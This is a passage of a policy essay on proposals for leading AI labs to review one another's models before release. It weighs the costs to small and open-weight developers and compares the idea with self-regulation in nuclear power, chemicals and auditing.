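|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $50 billion |
| Profit before reviews | $20 million | $10 billion |
| Three reviews at $10 million each | $30 million | $30 million |
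| Reviews as a share of revenue | 30% | 0.06% |
| Result after reviews | Loss of $10 million | Profit of $9.97 billion |

The same bill is 500 times heavier for the smaller company. The larger one could recover the money by raising prices 0.06%. The smaller one could save $20 million by submitting one model a year instead of three, but its customers would then wait longer for improvements while its competitor kept releasing new models.

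Charging companies a share of their revenue would remove most of the problem. A levy of 0.12% would raise slightly more than the same $60 million in total, with the smaller company paying $120,000 and the larger one $60 million. But the levy would cover only the reviewers' bill, and the smaller company would still need its own engineers to prepare the model, answer questions and fix what the reviewers found.

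That review fees would exclude small developers is still a prediction, but state AI laws offer some evidence that compliance burdens small companies more. Colorado and Utah require different disclosures, so a company has to run a separate process for each. AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, says a large company with a strong legal team can manage this, but the relative cost is much higher for a startup. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes a stronger claim in *Who Regulates AI?*, warning that a patchwork of state laws could make it harder for startups to keep pace with larger companies. The firm invests in startups, so it knows their costs but also profits from lighter rules. Disclosure is cheaper than testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology, so a full review would probably be a heavier burden than these state laws.

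### Finding staff to review others

Peer review also takes staff time, because each member has to examine the others' models. Suppose six companies each release three models a year and every member reviews all the others' releases. Each company then has 15 models to examine. If one review takes ten weeks of an employee's time, the reviews would occupy about three people full-time. That is a tenth of the workforce at a lab with 30 employees and a thousandth at a lab with 3,000.

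Admitting more small labs would make this worse. With twelve members, each would have to review 33 models, which would take between six and seven people at the thirty-person lab, more than a fifth of its staff. They would probably include its best safety researchers, who would have less time for the lab's own models.

The members could instead assign two reviewers to each release. Each of the twelve companies would then do six reviews a year, and the small lab would need little more than one person. The members could also let the lab pay a fee instead of reviewing, but it would then miss the early look at competitors' models that reviewers get and have less influence over how strictly the group judged models.

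No small developer has yet had to review other companies' models. The only published exchange of tests between leading labs, in 2025, was between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had plenty of staff. The claim that a duty to review would shut out small developers is therefore also a prediction, but it follows directly from Musk's suggestion that every company run its tests on the others' models.

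### Learning about threats late

Some companies already get information before others. The Frontier Model Forum's six members exchange warnings about vulnerabilities and threats, and in August officials described the unpublished federal framework only to companies they had invited.

Suppose a member finds a new jailbreak on 1 March that works on most models. The other members receive the warning that day and block it by 3 March. An outside developer learns of it on 1 April, when attackers are already using it. Its model has been easier to misuse than the members' models for most of a month, although its engineers may be just as good. A customer comparing the models would reasonably conclude that the members' were safer.

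The harm in this example is a prediction, since nobody has publicly traced a small developer's losses to a warning it missed. Members could also easily prevent it by passing urgent warnings to any developer able to act on them, perhaps a few days after fixing their own models. Members who wanted only safety from the exchange would lose almost nothing by doing this, because an accident at an outside developer could bring harsher rules for all of them.

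Members of a peer-review group would see competitors' models before release and would have a commercial reason not to share that access with outsiders. Giving every small developer the same access would also increase the risk of copying. Labs have not begun exchanging models before release, so this advantage is hypothetical.

### When buyers and suppliers demand approval

A voluntary review can become compulsory in practice if enough customers ask for it. Suppose the smaller company in the table earns $60 million of its $100 million revenue from banks and hospitals, and spends $20 million serving them. If these customers began to demand the members' approval, the company could either pay $30 million a year for reviews and make a loss of $10 million, or refuse, lose the customers and make a loss of $20 million. It would lose less by joining, even though no law requires it to.

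Insurers could have the same effect by charging more to cover companies that use unreviewed models. Government purchasing could have an even stronger effect. If federal agencies bought AI only from companies that followed the members' standards, a small developer without approval could not sell to one of the country's largest customers.

Suppliers can also exclude a company. Salop and Scheffman discuss a case in which the retailer Broadway-Hale allegedly persuaded many suppliers not to sell to another shop, Klor's. They point out that if those suppliers were the most efficient, the boycott would have raised Klor's costs even though the shop could still buy elsewhere.

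In AI, the essential suppliers are the large cloud companies. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* describes how the need for computing power led OpenAI and Anthropic into partnerships with Microsoft and Amazon. A smaller developer has less to offer in negotiating such a partnership. If the main cloud companies agreed to host only approved models, a small developer without approval would have to find another provider, probably at a higher price, or buy its own machines.

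This dependence on cloud companies is well established, but it is only a prediction that buyers will demand the members' approval. Their recent behaviour suggests otherwise. Masnick (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* how the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 disrupted the US market in July 2026. No American standards body had approved it, so many customers evidently care more about price and quality than about such approval. A hospital may be more cautious than a software startup, though, and one serious accident with an unreviewed model could change what buyers ask for.

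### Standards that open-weight models cannot meet

Suppose a standards body required every developer to be able to switch off a dangerous model within 24 hours. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can do this at almost no extra cost, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model can't, because other people already hold copies. That developer would have the same difficulty with a rule requiring developers to monitor how customers use a model or repair every copy after finding a flaw.

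This standard is close to Salop and Scheffman's example of a product standard that excludes competitors while costing the leader nothing, but it also addresses a real danger. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model if someone finds that it helps to make a biological weapon.

A rule requiring an off switch for every model would exclude weak open-weight models along with highly dangerous ones. A fairer rule would require more of open-weight developers before release and less afterwards. Reviewers could test the model with its safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads it can remove them, and set a stricter standard because a mistake would be permanent. A weak open-weight model could pass such a test, while a highly dangerous one would fail on safety grounds.

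In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing them, and most of the industry supported it. The signatories argued that open weights let many organisations build advanced models and that "competition is what keeps the gains of AI broadly shared". They added that a customer running its own copy of a model is less likely to become locked into one provider. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence had attracted attention. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

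Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on open models in name only, while supporting rules that would remove what makes them good. He is a strong critic of restrictions, and a company can believe open weights are dangerous without wanting to harm a competitor. Still, Anthropic is one of the three companies planning the Standards Authority, so its view of open weights could affect the standards that open-weight developers would have to meet. The Authority has not published any standards, so exclusion by this route remains a prediction.

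Much of the public argument for small developers comes from larger organisations with their own interests. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when many companies train and run models. Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in startups. By contrast, the chief executive of Cohere, who complained about a "cartel", was speaking for a developer that competes with the leaders.

### Delay by rivals

Hviid and Olczak include vexatious litigation, meaning lawsuits brought mainly to burden the defendant, whoever wins, among the ways to raise a competitor's fixed costs. An unfounded safety objection could work the same way, because the company that makes it benefits from the weeks its competitor spends replying.

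Delays are especially harmful to a company that depends on investors' money. Suppose a startup has $60 million in the bank and spends $15 million a month more than it earns, so its money will run out in four months. Two objections that each take two weeks to answer would use up about a quarter of that time. A company with $50 billion in revenue would lose some sales during the same delay but could easily pay its staff.

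Musk's plan wouldn't require a startup to wait. But a public warning from several leading labs might scare away its customers or make its investors delay their next payment, and the startup would have a harder time than Google convincing them that the labs were wrong.

The deliberate delay of a small developer has so far only been predicted. The closest real event is the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 after Amazon's report, but the government ordered that withdrawal, and Anthropic was one of the largest companies in the industry.

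### An agreed slowdown

A slowdown in frontier development could preserve the leading labs' position even if no one examined any models. Hassabis would let his proposed standards body coordinate a slowdown among those labs, and Dario Amodei called in September for frontier development to slow.

The effect on competition would depend on what the labs agreed to limit. In the earlier threshold example, the developer's best model scores 54 and the leaders' best scores 60. If both normally improve by one point a month, the developer is six months behind. If everyone agreed to improve at half that speed, the gap would still be six points, but the developer would need twelve months to reach 60.

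If the leaders alone slowed to half speed, the smaller developer would gain half a point a month and catch up after a year. The leaders would therefore want it to join the agreement, and they would have a respectable safety reason, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it.

A limit on ability would disadvantage the smaller developer less than a limit on speed. Suppose no company could go beyond a score of 66 until researchers had found adequate safeguards. The leaders would reach that score in six months and the smaller developer in twelve, which would close the gap. This limit could offer the same protection against more dangerous models without keeping the companies in their current order.

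A slowdown that applied to every developer would also give the leaders more time to earn money from their existing models before competitors caught up. A startup that had promised investors a better model within the year would have nothing new to show them.

There is also reason to doubt that the leading companies want a slowdown for commercial advantage. They have borrowed and raised enormous sums on the expectation of rapid progress, and Axios points out that the people lobbying hardest for regulation also have the most to lose from a slowdown. Freezing the current ranking might help a company with a small lead, but not one that expected to pull further ahead. The prediction that a slowdown would entrench the leaders is much stronger for a uniform limit on the speed of progress than for a limit on models' abilities.

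### Would exempting smaller developers solve the problem?

Hassabis's main answer to these worries is that his scheme would exempt any model below the frontier. New York legislators took the same approach, according to AI Frontiers, limiting their proposals to the largest frontier models to spare smaller companies the cost. Thomas argues that compliance costs are "not a meaningful moat" because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power. The table compares both replies with the seven routes.

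| Route to exclusion | "Smaller developers would be exempt" | "Frontier models already cost billions" |
|---|---|---|
| Review fees | Answered until the developer reaches the threshold | Answered for companies that spend billions |
| Staff to review others | Answered if exempt developers owe no reviews | Mostly answered for the same companies |
| Late information about threats and rivals' models | Not answered | Not answered |
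| Approval demanded by buyers and suppliers | Not answered, and possibly made worse | Only the price of approval is answered |
| Standards unsuited to open weights | Answered until the model reaches the threshold | Not answered |
| Delay by rivals | Answered until the model reaches the threshold | Not answered |
| Agreed slowdown | Answered if exempt developers may continue at full speed | Not answered |

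Exempting small developers from review can make buyers more likely to shut them out, because they have no approval to show cautious customers. A standards body could offer exempt developers an optional review at a price they can afford. Those that sell to hospitals could then apply, and others could save the money if their customers don't care about approval.

The exemption also ends just as a developer becomes a serious competitor to the leaders. Reduced fees for the developer's first two or three reviews would make the loss of the exemption less abrupt.

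### Do frontier costs make compliance trivial?

Thomas's reply is convincing for a company that trains frontier models from scratch. If it spends $3 billion a year on computing power and staff, the hypothetical $30 million for reviews adds 1% to its costs. One objection, based on Hviid and Olczak's model, is that even a small increase can decide whether a barely profitable company stays in the market. If the company expected a profit of $20 million, the reviews would turn it into a loss of $10 million. But investors in frontier labs often accept years of losses in the hope of a much larger return, so few would withdraw because of the reviews.

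The reply is weaker for companies that reach the threshold cheaply. Suppose better methods cut the cost of training a model to a given score from $1 billion now to $100 million in two years. The $30 million for reviews would grow from 3% of the training cost to 30%. A startup might spend only $2 million adapting someone else's open-weight model. If the scheme treated the adapted model as a new one, a single $10 million review would cost five times as much as the adaptation.

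How often this happens will depend on how the market develops. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures, based on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. In one, each generation needs more computing power, data and capital than the last, and the largest technology companies dominate. Thomas would be right in that future, since review fees would hardly matter beside the other costs. In another, the price of training falls sharply and many more companies catch up. A fixed fee could keep those companies out. Gahntz thinks the market's structure is still unsettled, so a scheme that assumes only billionaires can build frontier models might help make that true.

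### Are capital and computing power the larger barrier?

A related reply is that small developers have much bigger problems than safety reviews. Corrigan lists four points at which large technology companies can hold back competitors: computing power, training data, access to existing models and channels for reaching customers. Training can be so expensive that others don't try to match it, and a popular product brings in data that helps improve the next one.

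This is probably right about the present market. Even without any proposal for peer review, a lab with thirty employees couldn't afford the chips to compete with Google. Anyone who mainly wants more competition would do better to start with Corrigan's own goals, which include more competition among suppliers of computing power and open distribution for AI products.

But review can shut out small developers even if the need for money and chips is a larger barrier. A developer that has raised the money and rented the chips can still lose customers because it lacks approval, or spend its last months of funding responding to a competitor's objection. Review would then burden most the few newcomers that had overcome the larger barrier.

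The same companies may also control both kinds of barrier. Google sells computing power, develops frontier models and is helping to plan the Standards Authority. Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing power, and both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. A small developer could come to depend on one company for servers, warnings about new threats and a favourable vote on its model, while competing with that company for customers.

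## Did peer review make nuclear power and chemicals safer?

The costs that peer review could impose on small developers would be easier to justify if it made AI safer. Labs have not yet reviewed one another's unreleased models, so the evidence must come from other industries. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, and the plants have since become much safer. Chemical companies adopted a looser programme at the end of the 1980s. According to one study, it reduced accidents, but none of the main studies found that it reduced pollution.

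### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. An industry leader quoted in NEI Insight (1999) said the accident had taught utilities that they were all "held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us".

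The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods in 2011, while considering whether oil companies should copy them. There were then 26 utilities running 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for just that inspection from companies other than the one under review. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and up to two more on the report. Musk's plan would give reviewers one or two weeks in total.

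INPO gives each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the grades from the public. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut the plant, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, about 40% of the total. One chief executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

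INPO has no legal authority over the utilities (GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991), but they insure their plants through a company they own jointly, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with top INPO grades. The insurer also requires each plant owner to belong to INPO or prove that it has equivalent oversight. No owner had ever tried the second option, according to the oil spill commission, and a company that left INPO would probably soon lose its insurance.

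Insurers have therefore made a voluntary arrangement almost compulsory, and they might do the same with AI reviews. The American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* shows that at least one newcomer has recently been admitted. But one admission is weak evidence about how a club of AI labs would treat a small competitor.

Inspections on this scale are expensive. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, more than six times what the government's AI testing unit, CAISI, receives now. Utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned, and INPO matched the industry's salaries to hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

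### What happened at Peach Bottom

The usual example of INPO's power is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. Inspectors began reporting serious problems there in December 1984. According to the oil spill commission, the inspectors' concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, to shut the plant in 1987. INPO then criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

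Correspondence that a Philadelphia Electric executive sent to the NRC (Austin, 1988) suggests that INPO deserves less credit for the shutdown. It includes a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of the company's board. INPO had given Peach Bottom a 5 after an inspection in December 1985, then improved the grade to 4 the following autumn. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the shutdown because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had told managers first, without result.

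Pate admitted that conditions had been worse than the company had told INPO. Staff interviewed by the company described operators playing video games and, once, everyone in the control room asleep. INPO had to argue with the company to see those interviews. In late 1987, when INPO's inspectors described the problems they were still finding, the company's chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised that it had just reorganised.

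INPO had criticized the plant confidentially for more than two years without getting its problems fixed. It had more influence after the shutdown, when the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. Pate then took his complaints to the board and asked the company to share them with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Reactors certainly became safer and more reliable. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's chief executive gave the oil spill commission in 2010:

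| Measure | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor each year | About 7 | Typically none |
| Output as a share of the maximum | About 63% | About 91% |
| Workers' routine radiation exposure | Six times the 2010 level | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

INPO has a stake in these figures, but the NRC describes the same trend in a fact sheet. The NRC also reports that the average number of significant reactor events per year has stayed close to zero for more than 25 years.

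In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees made the main case for giving INPO much of the credit. He called its form of self-regulation a surprising success. Drawing on well over one hundred interviews, he described an industry that had changed its habits. Before the accident, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Interviews are good evidence of how INPO influenced managers, but they can't show how many accidents it prevented.

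The safety figures can't show that either, because the government's regulator, the NRC, inspected the same plants and could fine or close them. An NRC staff paper says that industry-wide indicators measure the combined results of the industry's work and the NRC's. Even the industry's lobby group, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so researchers have no similar plants outside it to compare. The figures also record mostly small events. Another NRC staff paper says that unforeseen events can still occur, so a long run of good years doesn't prove that the risk of a disaster has fallen as much as the risk of small events.

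The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was relying on INPO instead of doing its own inspections. But in 1982 the NRC had cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was doing something similar. About 12 times in two years, the NRC had also decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already sent plant operators a warning, which the public did not receive.

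### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care. The main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in the late 1980s and required every member to take part.

The programme had more than 100 recommended practices but let each company set its own targets and assess its own progress. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" without giving an amount. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) observed that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes but had never done so.

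King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Members owned roughly a third of the facilities. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of that size and product type. Members polluted more than similar companies to begin with and improved more slowly.

The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the study. The results are therefore better evidence that Responsible Care didn't help than that it did harm.

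Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same period, so a before-and-after comparison like the one for nuclear power would have made Responsible Care look like a great success. It looked ineffective only when researchers compared its members with companies that had not joined.

In a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to deal with the problem that dirtier companies may be more likely to join. They examined 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001, and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs the company less, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although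 nothing has changed in Louisiana. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't make it much cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

On this comparison, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled nearly four years of progress. King and Lenox suggest this could happen because membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes careless companies look like careful ones, and a company under less public pressure may make less effort. A badge showing that rivals had approved an AI model could likewise make a careless lab look careful.

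### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two economists found the opposite result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 per 100 plants. Even on that estimate, the programme avoided losses of $180 million a year.

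One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, also suggest that companies follow safety rules out of self-interest, but found no significant reduction in accidents between 1995 and 2010. The programme may have helped mainly in its early years, or other companies may have caught up.

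If the same is true of AI, labs would be more willing to help one another prevent break-ins or leaks of their models than to reduce harms that fall mostly on other people. For example, they would have less reason to object to a model that slightly increased fraud everywhere, because no one could trace most of the damage to its developer.

### Did outside checks help?

The chemical industry tried peer review before it tried outside auditors. From 1996, staff from other companies visited members' headquarters and plants to review how the members were carrying out the programme. According to Li and colleagues, these visits were not audits and did not check for breaches of regulations. In 1998 a campaign group asked members for information that the programme required them to share, and only 25% of the facilities were willing and able to provide it.

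By October 2002 the association was answering King and Lenox's criticism by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 every member also had to have an independent auditor certify its management practices every three years.

Certification made no measurable difference in two studies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison of 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Either study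 could have missed a small benefit.

A likely explanation is that the auditors certified how companies managed safety and pollution, not how much they polluted. The White House accord has a similar weakness, because its auditors will check each AI lab against the lab's own standards.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI labs?

King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with INPO, which they thought had probably succeeded because a regulator could punish companies that cheated. The table lists the main differences between the two programmes.

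| Condition | Nuclear power | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for poor performance | Embarrassment before other chief executives, dearer insurance, possible referral to the NRC | Mainly informal pressure; no expulsions by 2000 |
| A regulator in reserve | The NRC inspected plants and could close them | Regulators enforced the law, but not the programme's codes |
| Competition between members | Limited by regulation | Members competed for customers |
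| Shared harm from one member's failure | Very high | High after a disaster, low for ordinary pollution |

Two industries are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. INPO also had only 26 utilities to monitor, while Responsible Care had about 160 member companies by 1996. AI is closer to nuclear power in this respect, because there are few frontier labs.

None of the voluntary AI plans ties insurance to review results, as INPO's system does for nuclear plants. Musk's plan relies on public warnings and the fear of lawsuits. A public warning could hurt a lab more than a private grade, but the prospect of one would also give labs more reason to hide problems from reviewers. An insurer owned jointly by the labs could penalize them less publicly, by charging more to those with poor results. Since the labs would share the cost of one another's accidents, each would want the others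 inspected properly.

The withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed that the government can punish an AI company. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had published rules, a legal duty to enforce them and its own inspectors at the plants, who read the reports of INPO, the industry's peer review body. AI labs can't easily tell what would make the government act, so the threat of punishment gives them less reason to meet any particular standard. Even electric utilities have policed themselves badly without a regulator behind them. According to the oil spill commission, they adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of it.

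**Competition** is the biggest difference between AI labs and nuclear operators. A utility gained little when inspectors found fault with another company's reactor, so it had little reason to exaggerate. An AI lab can win customers if a rival's launch is delayed, so its reviewers have the bad incentive described earlier. Competitors can still cooperate in some ways. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how an engineer from Exelon spent a week helping a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor. But Exelon was advising on how to run a reactor, not deciding whether Entergy could sell its electricity.

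Trade secrets also make peer review harder. The oil spill commission warned that drilling companies might not want competitors' staff to see their technology, which varied more than reactor designs did. AI labs guard their methods at least as closely as drilling companies do.

A serious AI accident would probably bring stricter rules for every lab, but nuclear operators share more of the harm from one another's accidents. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that federal liability law made them insure one another, so each could have to help pay for another's disaster. By contrast, an AI lab might gain from a rival's accident if worried customers switched to its model. The chemical industry shows that a shared reputation is not enough to make self-regulation work. Public approval of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and every company suffered, yet Responsible Care still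 failed to reduce members' pollution.

AI labs could reduce the problem of competition by copying what INPO inspects as well as who inspects. INPO examines how a company runs its plants year-round. Visiting teams could likewise examine how a lab secures its models, tests them internally and responds to incidents. A poor grade would lead to repairs and another visit rather than a delayed launch, so rivals would gain less from giving one. The visits could also catch dangers during internal testing, but they would expose more secrets than testing a model from outside, so permanent inspectors would have to do the most sensitive work.

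Outsiders would also need a way to tell whether the visits worked. Researchers could test Responsible Care because federal law made chemical plants report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the programme. A similar test for AI would be possible only if all developers, inside and outside the review group, had to report incidents in the same way.

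## What happened when auditors and stockbrokers policed themselves?

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's accounts and tells investors whether they are reliable. For about 25 years, American firms that audited listed companies reviewed one another's work, and some reviewers competed directly with the firms they reviewed. The firms published the results of these reviews, which let researchers check whether the results meant anything. In 2002 Congress gave the job to a public overseer, and hundreds of small firms then left the market. Auditing is therefore the closest comparison for both peer review and licensing of AI. Stockbroking is also useful because several AI plans copy its self-regulatory body, FINRA.

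### How auditors reviewed one another

In 1976, after a series of corporate frauds, a congressional subcommittee proposed that the government inspect auditors. The profession's main association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), started its own peer review programme the next year, but too few firms volunteered. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies, reports that large firms wanted to make reviews compulsory and small firms opposed it. The SEC threatened to start government inspections if the profession kept refusing. AICPA members voted against compulsory review once, then accepted it in January 1988.

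About 1,200 firms belonged to the AICPA's section for auditors of listed companies by 2001, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Each firm had a review every three years. It could choose another firm to do the review, or ask the AICPA or an association of accounting firms to assemble a team, and more than 90% chose another firm. The AICPA did not allow a firm to review its own reviewer.

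Reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of files to judge whether the firm had good procedures and followed them, but they did not redo the audits. The rules also barred them from examining any audit under litigation, which excluded some of the audits most likely to have gone wrong. In one survey that Löhlein cites, almost half the firms admitted working on the selected files before handing them over, and a fifth had chosen which audits the reviewers would see. An AI lab that could choose which version of its model to submit would have a similar advantage.

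### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting it had overstated its earnings. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then the fifth-largest accounting firm. A month later, Andersen announced that its competitor Deloitte & Touche had reviewed 240 of its audits and found "reasonable assurance" that its quality controls met professional standards. Deloitte had also reviewed Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*.

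Deloitte had made extra checks on Andersen because of Enron. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) listed the faults it found in some of Andersen's documentation and in the firm's communication with clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee an audit. Deloitte still passed the firm overall. Andersen soon admitted that it had shredded documents about Enron, and it collapsed within the year.

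Deloitte could expect to win clients if Andersen failed, which gave it a reason to review Andersen harshly. But it may have feared a harsh review in return, because only five firms were that large, even though reciprocal reviews were banned. Alternatively, Deloitte may have reported honestly on what it examined, since a firm can have good written procedures and still approve misleading accounts for an important client. Complaints of leniency were not limited to this review, however. CNN (2002) relayed a newspaper report that reviewers' final assessments often ignored mistakes.

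The Public Oversight Board was supposed to guard against this. It appointed its own five members and set its own budget, but the accounting firms' dues paid for it, and its chairman had been a partner at Andersen until 1981. The SEC asked for special reviews of whether auditors were independent of their clients, but in May 2000 the AICPA's section for these firms refused to fund them. The largest firms then agreed to a more limited version, but 21 months later the board had not managed to carry it out. In January 2002 the board learned that the SEC and the profession had discussed a new regulator without it, and voted to disband.

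A standards body funded by AI labs could end up in the same position. The right to set its own budget would not protect it if the labs could refuse to pay. In its final report, the board recommended a replacement funded by fees on listed companies. The new body's staff would inspect the largest auditors. Other firms would still review the smaller ones, but the new body would choose and pay the reviewers. Having an independent body choose and pay reviewers would suit AI peer review too, because developers could not then choose a friendly examiner.

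### Did the reviews tell clients anything?

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, found that peer reviews had some value, although the Andersen case suggests they were worthless. They collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003, one for each firm, and counted the listed clients that each firm gained and lost in the year after its review. They left out Andersen because Deloitte completed its review of the firm as the Enron scandal was unfolding.

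| Reviewer's opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 13.2% | 6.4% |
| Passed, with at least one significant weakness | 507 | −0.3% | 14.0% | 13.8% |
| Modified or adverse (serious weaknesses) | 41 | −6.8% | 4.9% | 29.3% |

Two findings by Hilary and Lennox suggest that clients learned something new from the opinions, rather than leaving the worst firms because they already knew the work was poor. First, the opinions were not linked to client changes in the year before publication. Second, clients reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves, such as faults in a firm's internal controls, but not to weaknesses they could have seen. The opinions were also somewhat related to real quality, because firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients that the SEC had disciplined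 for misleading accounts.

However, only 4% of firms received a modified or adverse opinion, and Hilary and Lennox accept that reviewers may have missed serious problems. In another survey, only 28% of audit committees had looked at the opinions before choosing an auditor.

Reviewers were harsher on firms they competed with, which is the finding most relevant to Musk's plan. Hilary and Lennox assumed that two firms competed if both were national or had offices near each other. Reviewers may have been harsher because they were more careful, or because they wanted to take a rival's clients. Firms that considered an opinion unfair could say so in a letter to the AICPA. Hilary and Lennox read all the letters and found no firm that disagreed with its review, so outright sabotage was probably rare.

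This is encouraging for AI peer review, but most auditors had chosen their own reviewers and were unlikely to pick a hostile one. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that firms were also more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion. Under Musk's plan, a developer could not avoid a hostile competitor. That competitor could also gain more than a hostile audit reviewer, because an objection could delay an AI model's launch, while a bad audit review made a firm lose some clients.

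About a fifth of the firms reviewed others, and these reviewers received better opinions themselves, even after Hilary and Lennox allowed for firm size. This may reflect favouritism among insiders, or the reviewers may have been better auditors. If AI labs judged fellow reviewers more gently, a developer too small to review anyone would face a stricter test.

Published opinions could also help small firms. Some reportedly used a clean opinion to win clients from larger competitors, and Hilary and Lennox found no sign that clients' reactions depended on the firm's size. A little-known AI developer might use a good review in the same way, if reviewers published it and customers trusted it.

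### The public overseer and the small firms that left

In 2002, the SEC's chairman announced his plan for a new regulator and said that "the era of self-regulation of the accounting profession is over" (Accountancy Age's *The self-regulation conundrum*). That July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is formally private, but the SEC appoints its board and must approve its budget and rules. Listed companies pay the fees that fund it, so auditors cannot withhold its money.

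The act brought in something close to licensing. A firm had to register with the PCAOB before it could audit a listed company. The PCAOB inspected firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the rest every three years. It chose the inspectors, who could not be current employees of audit firms. Peer review continued for audits of private companies.

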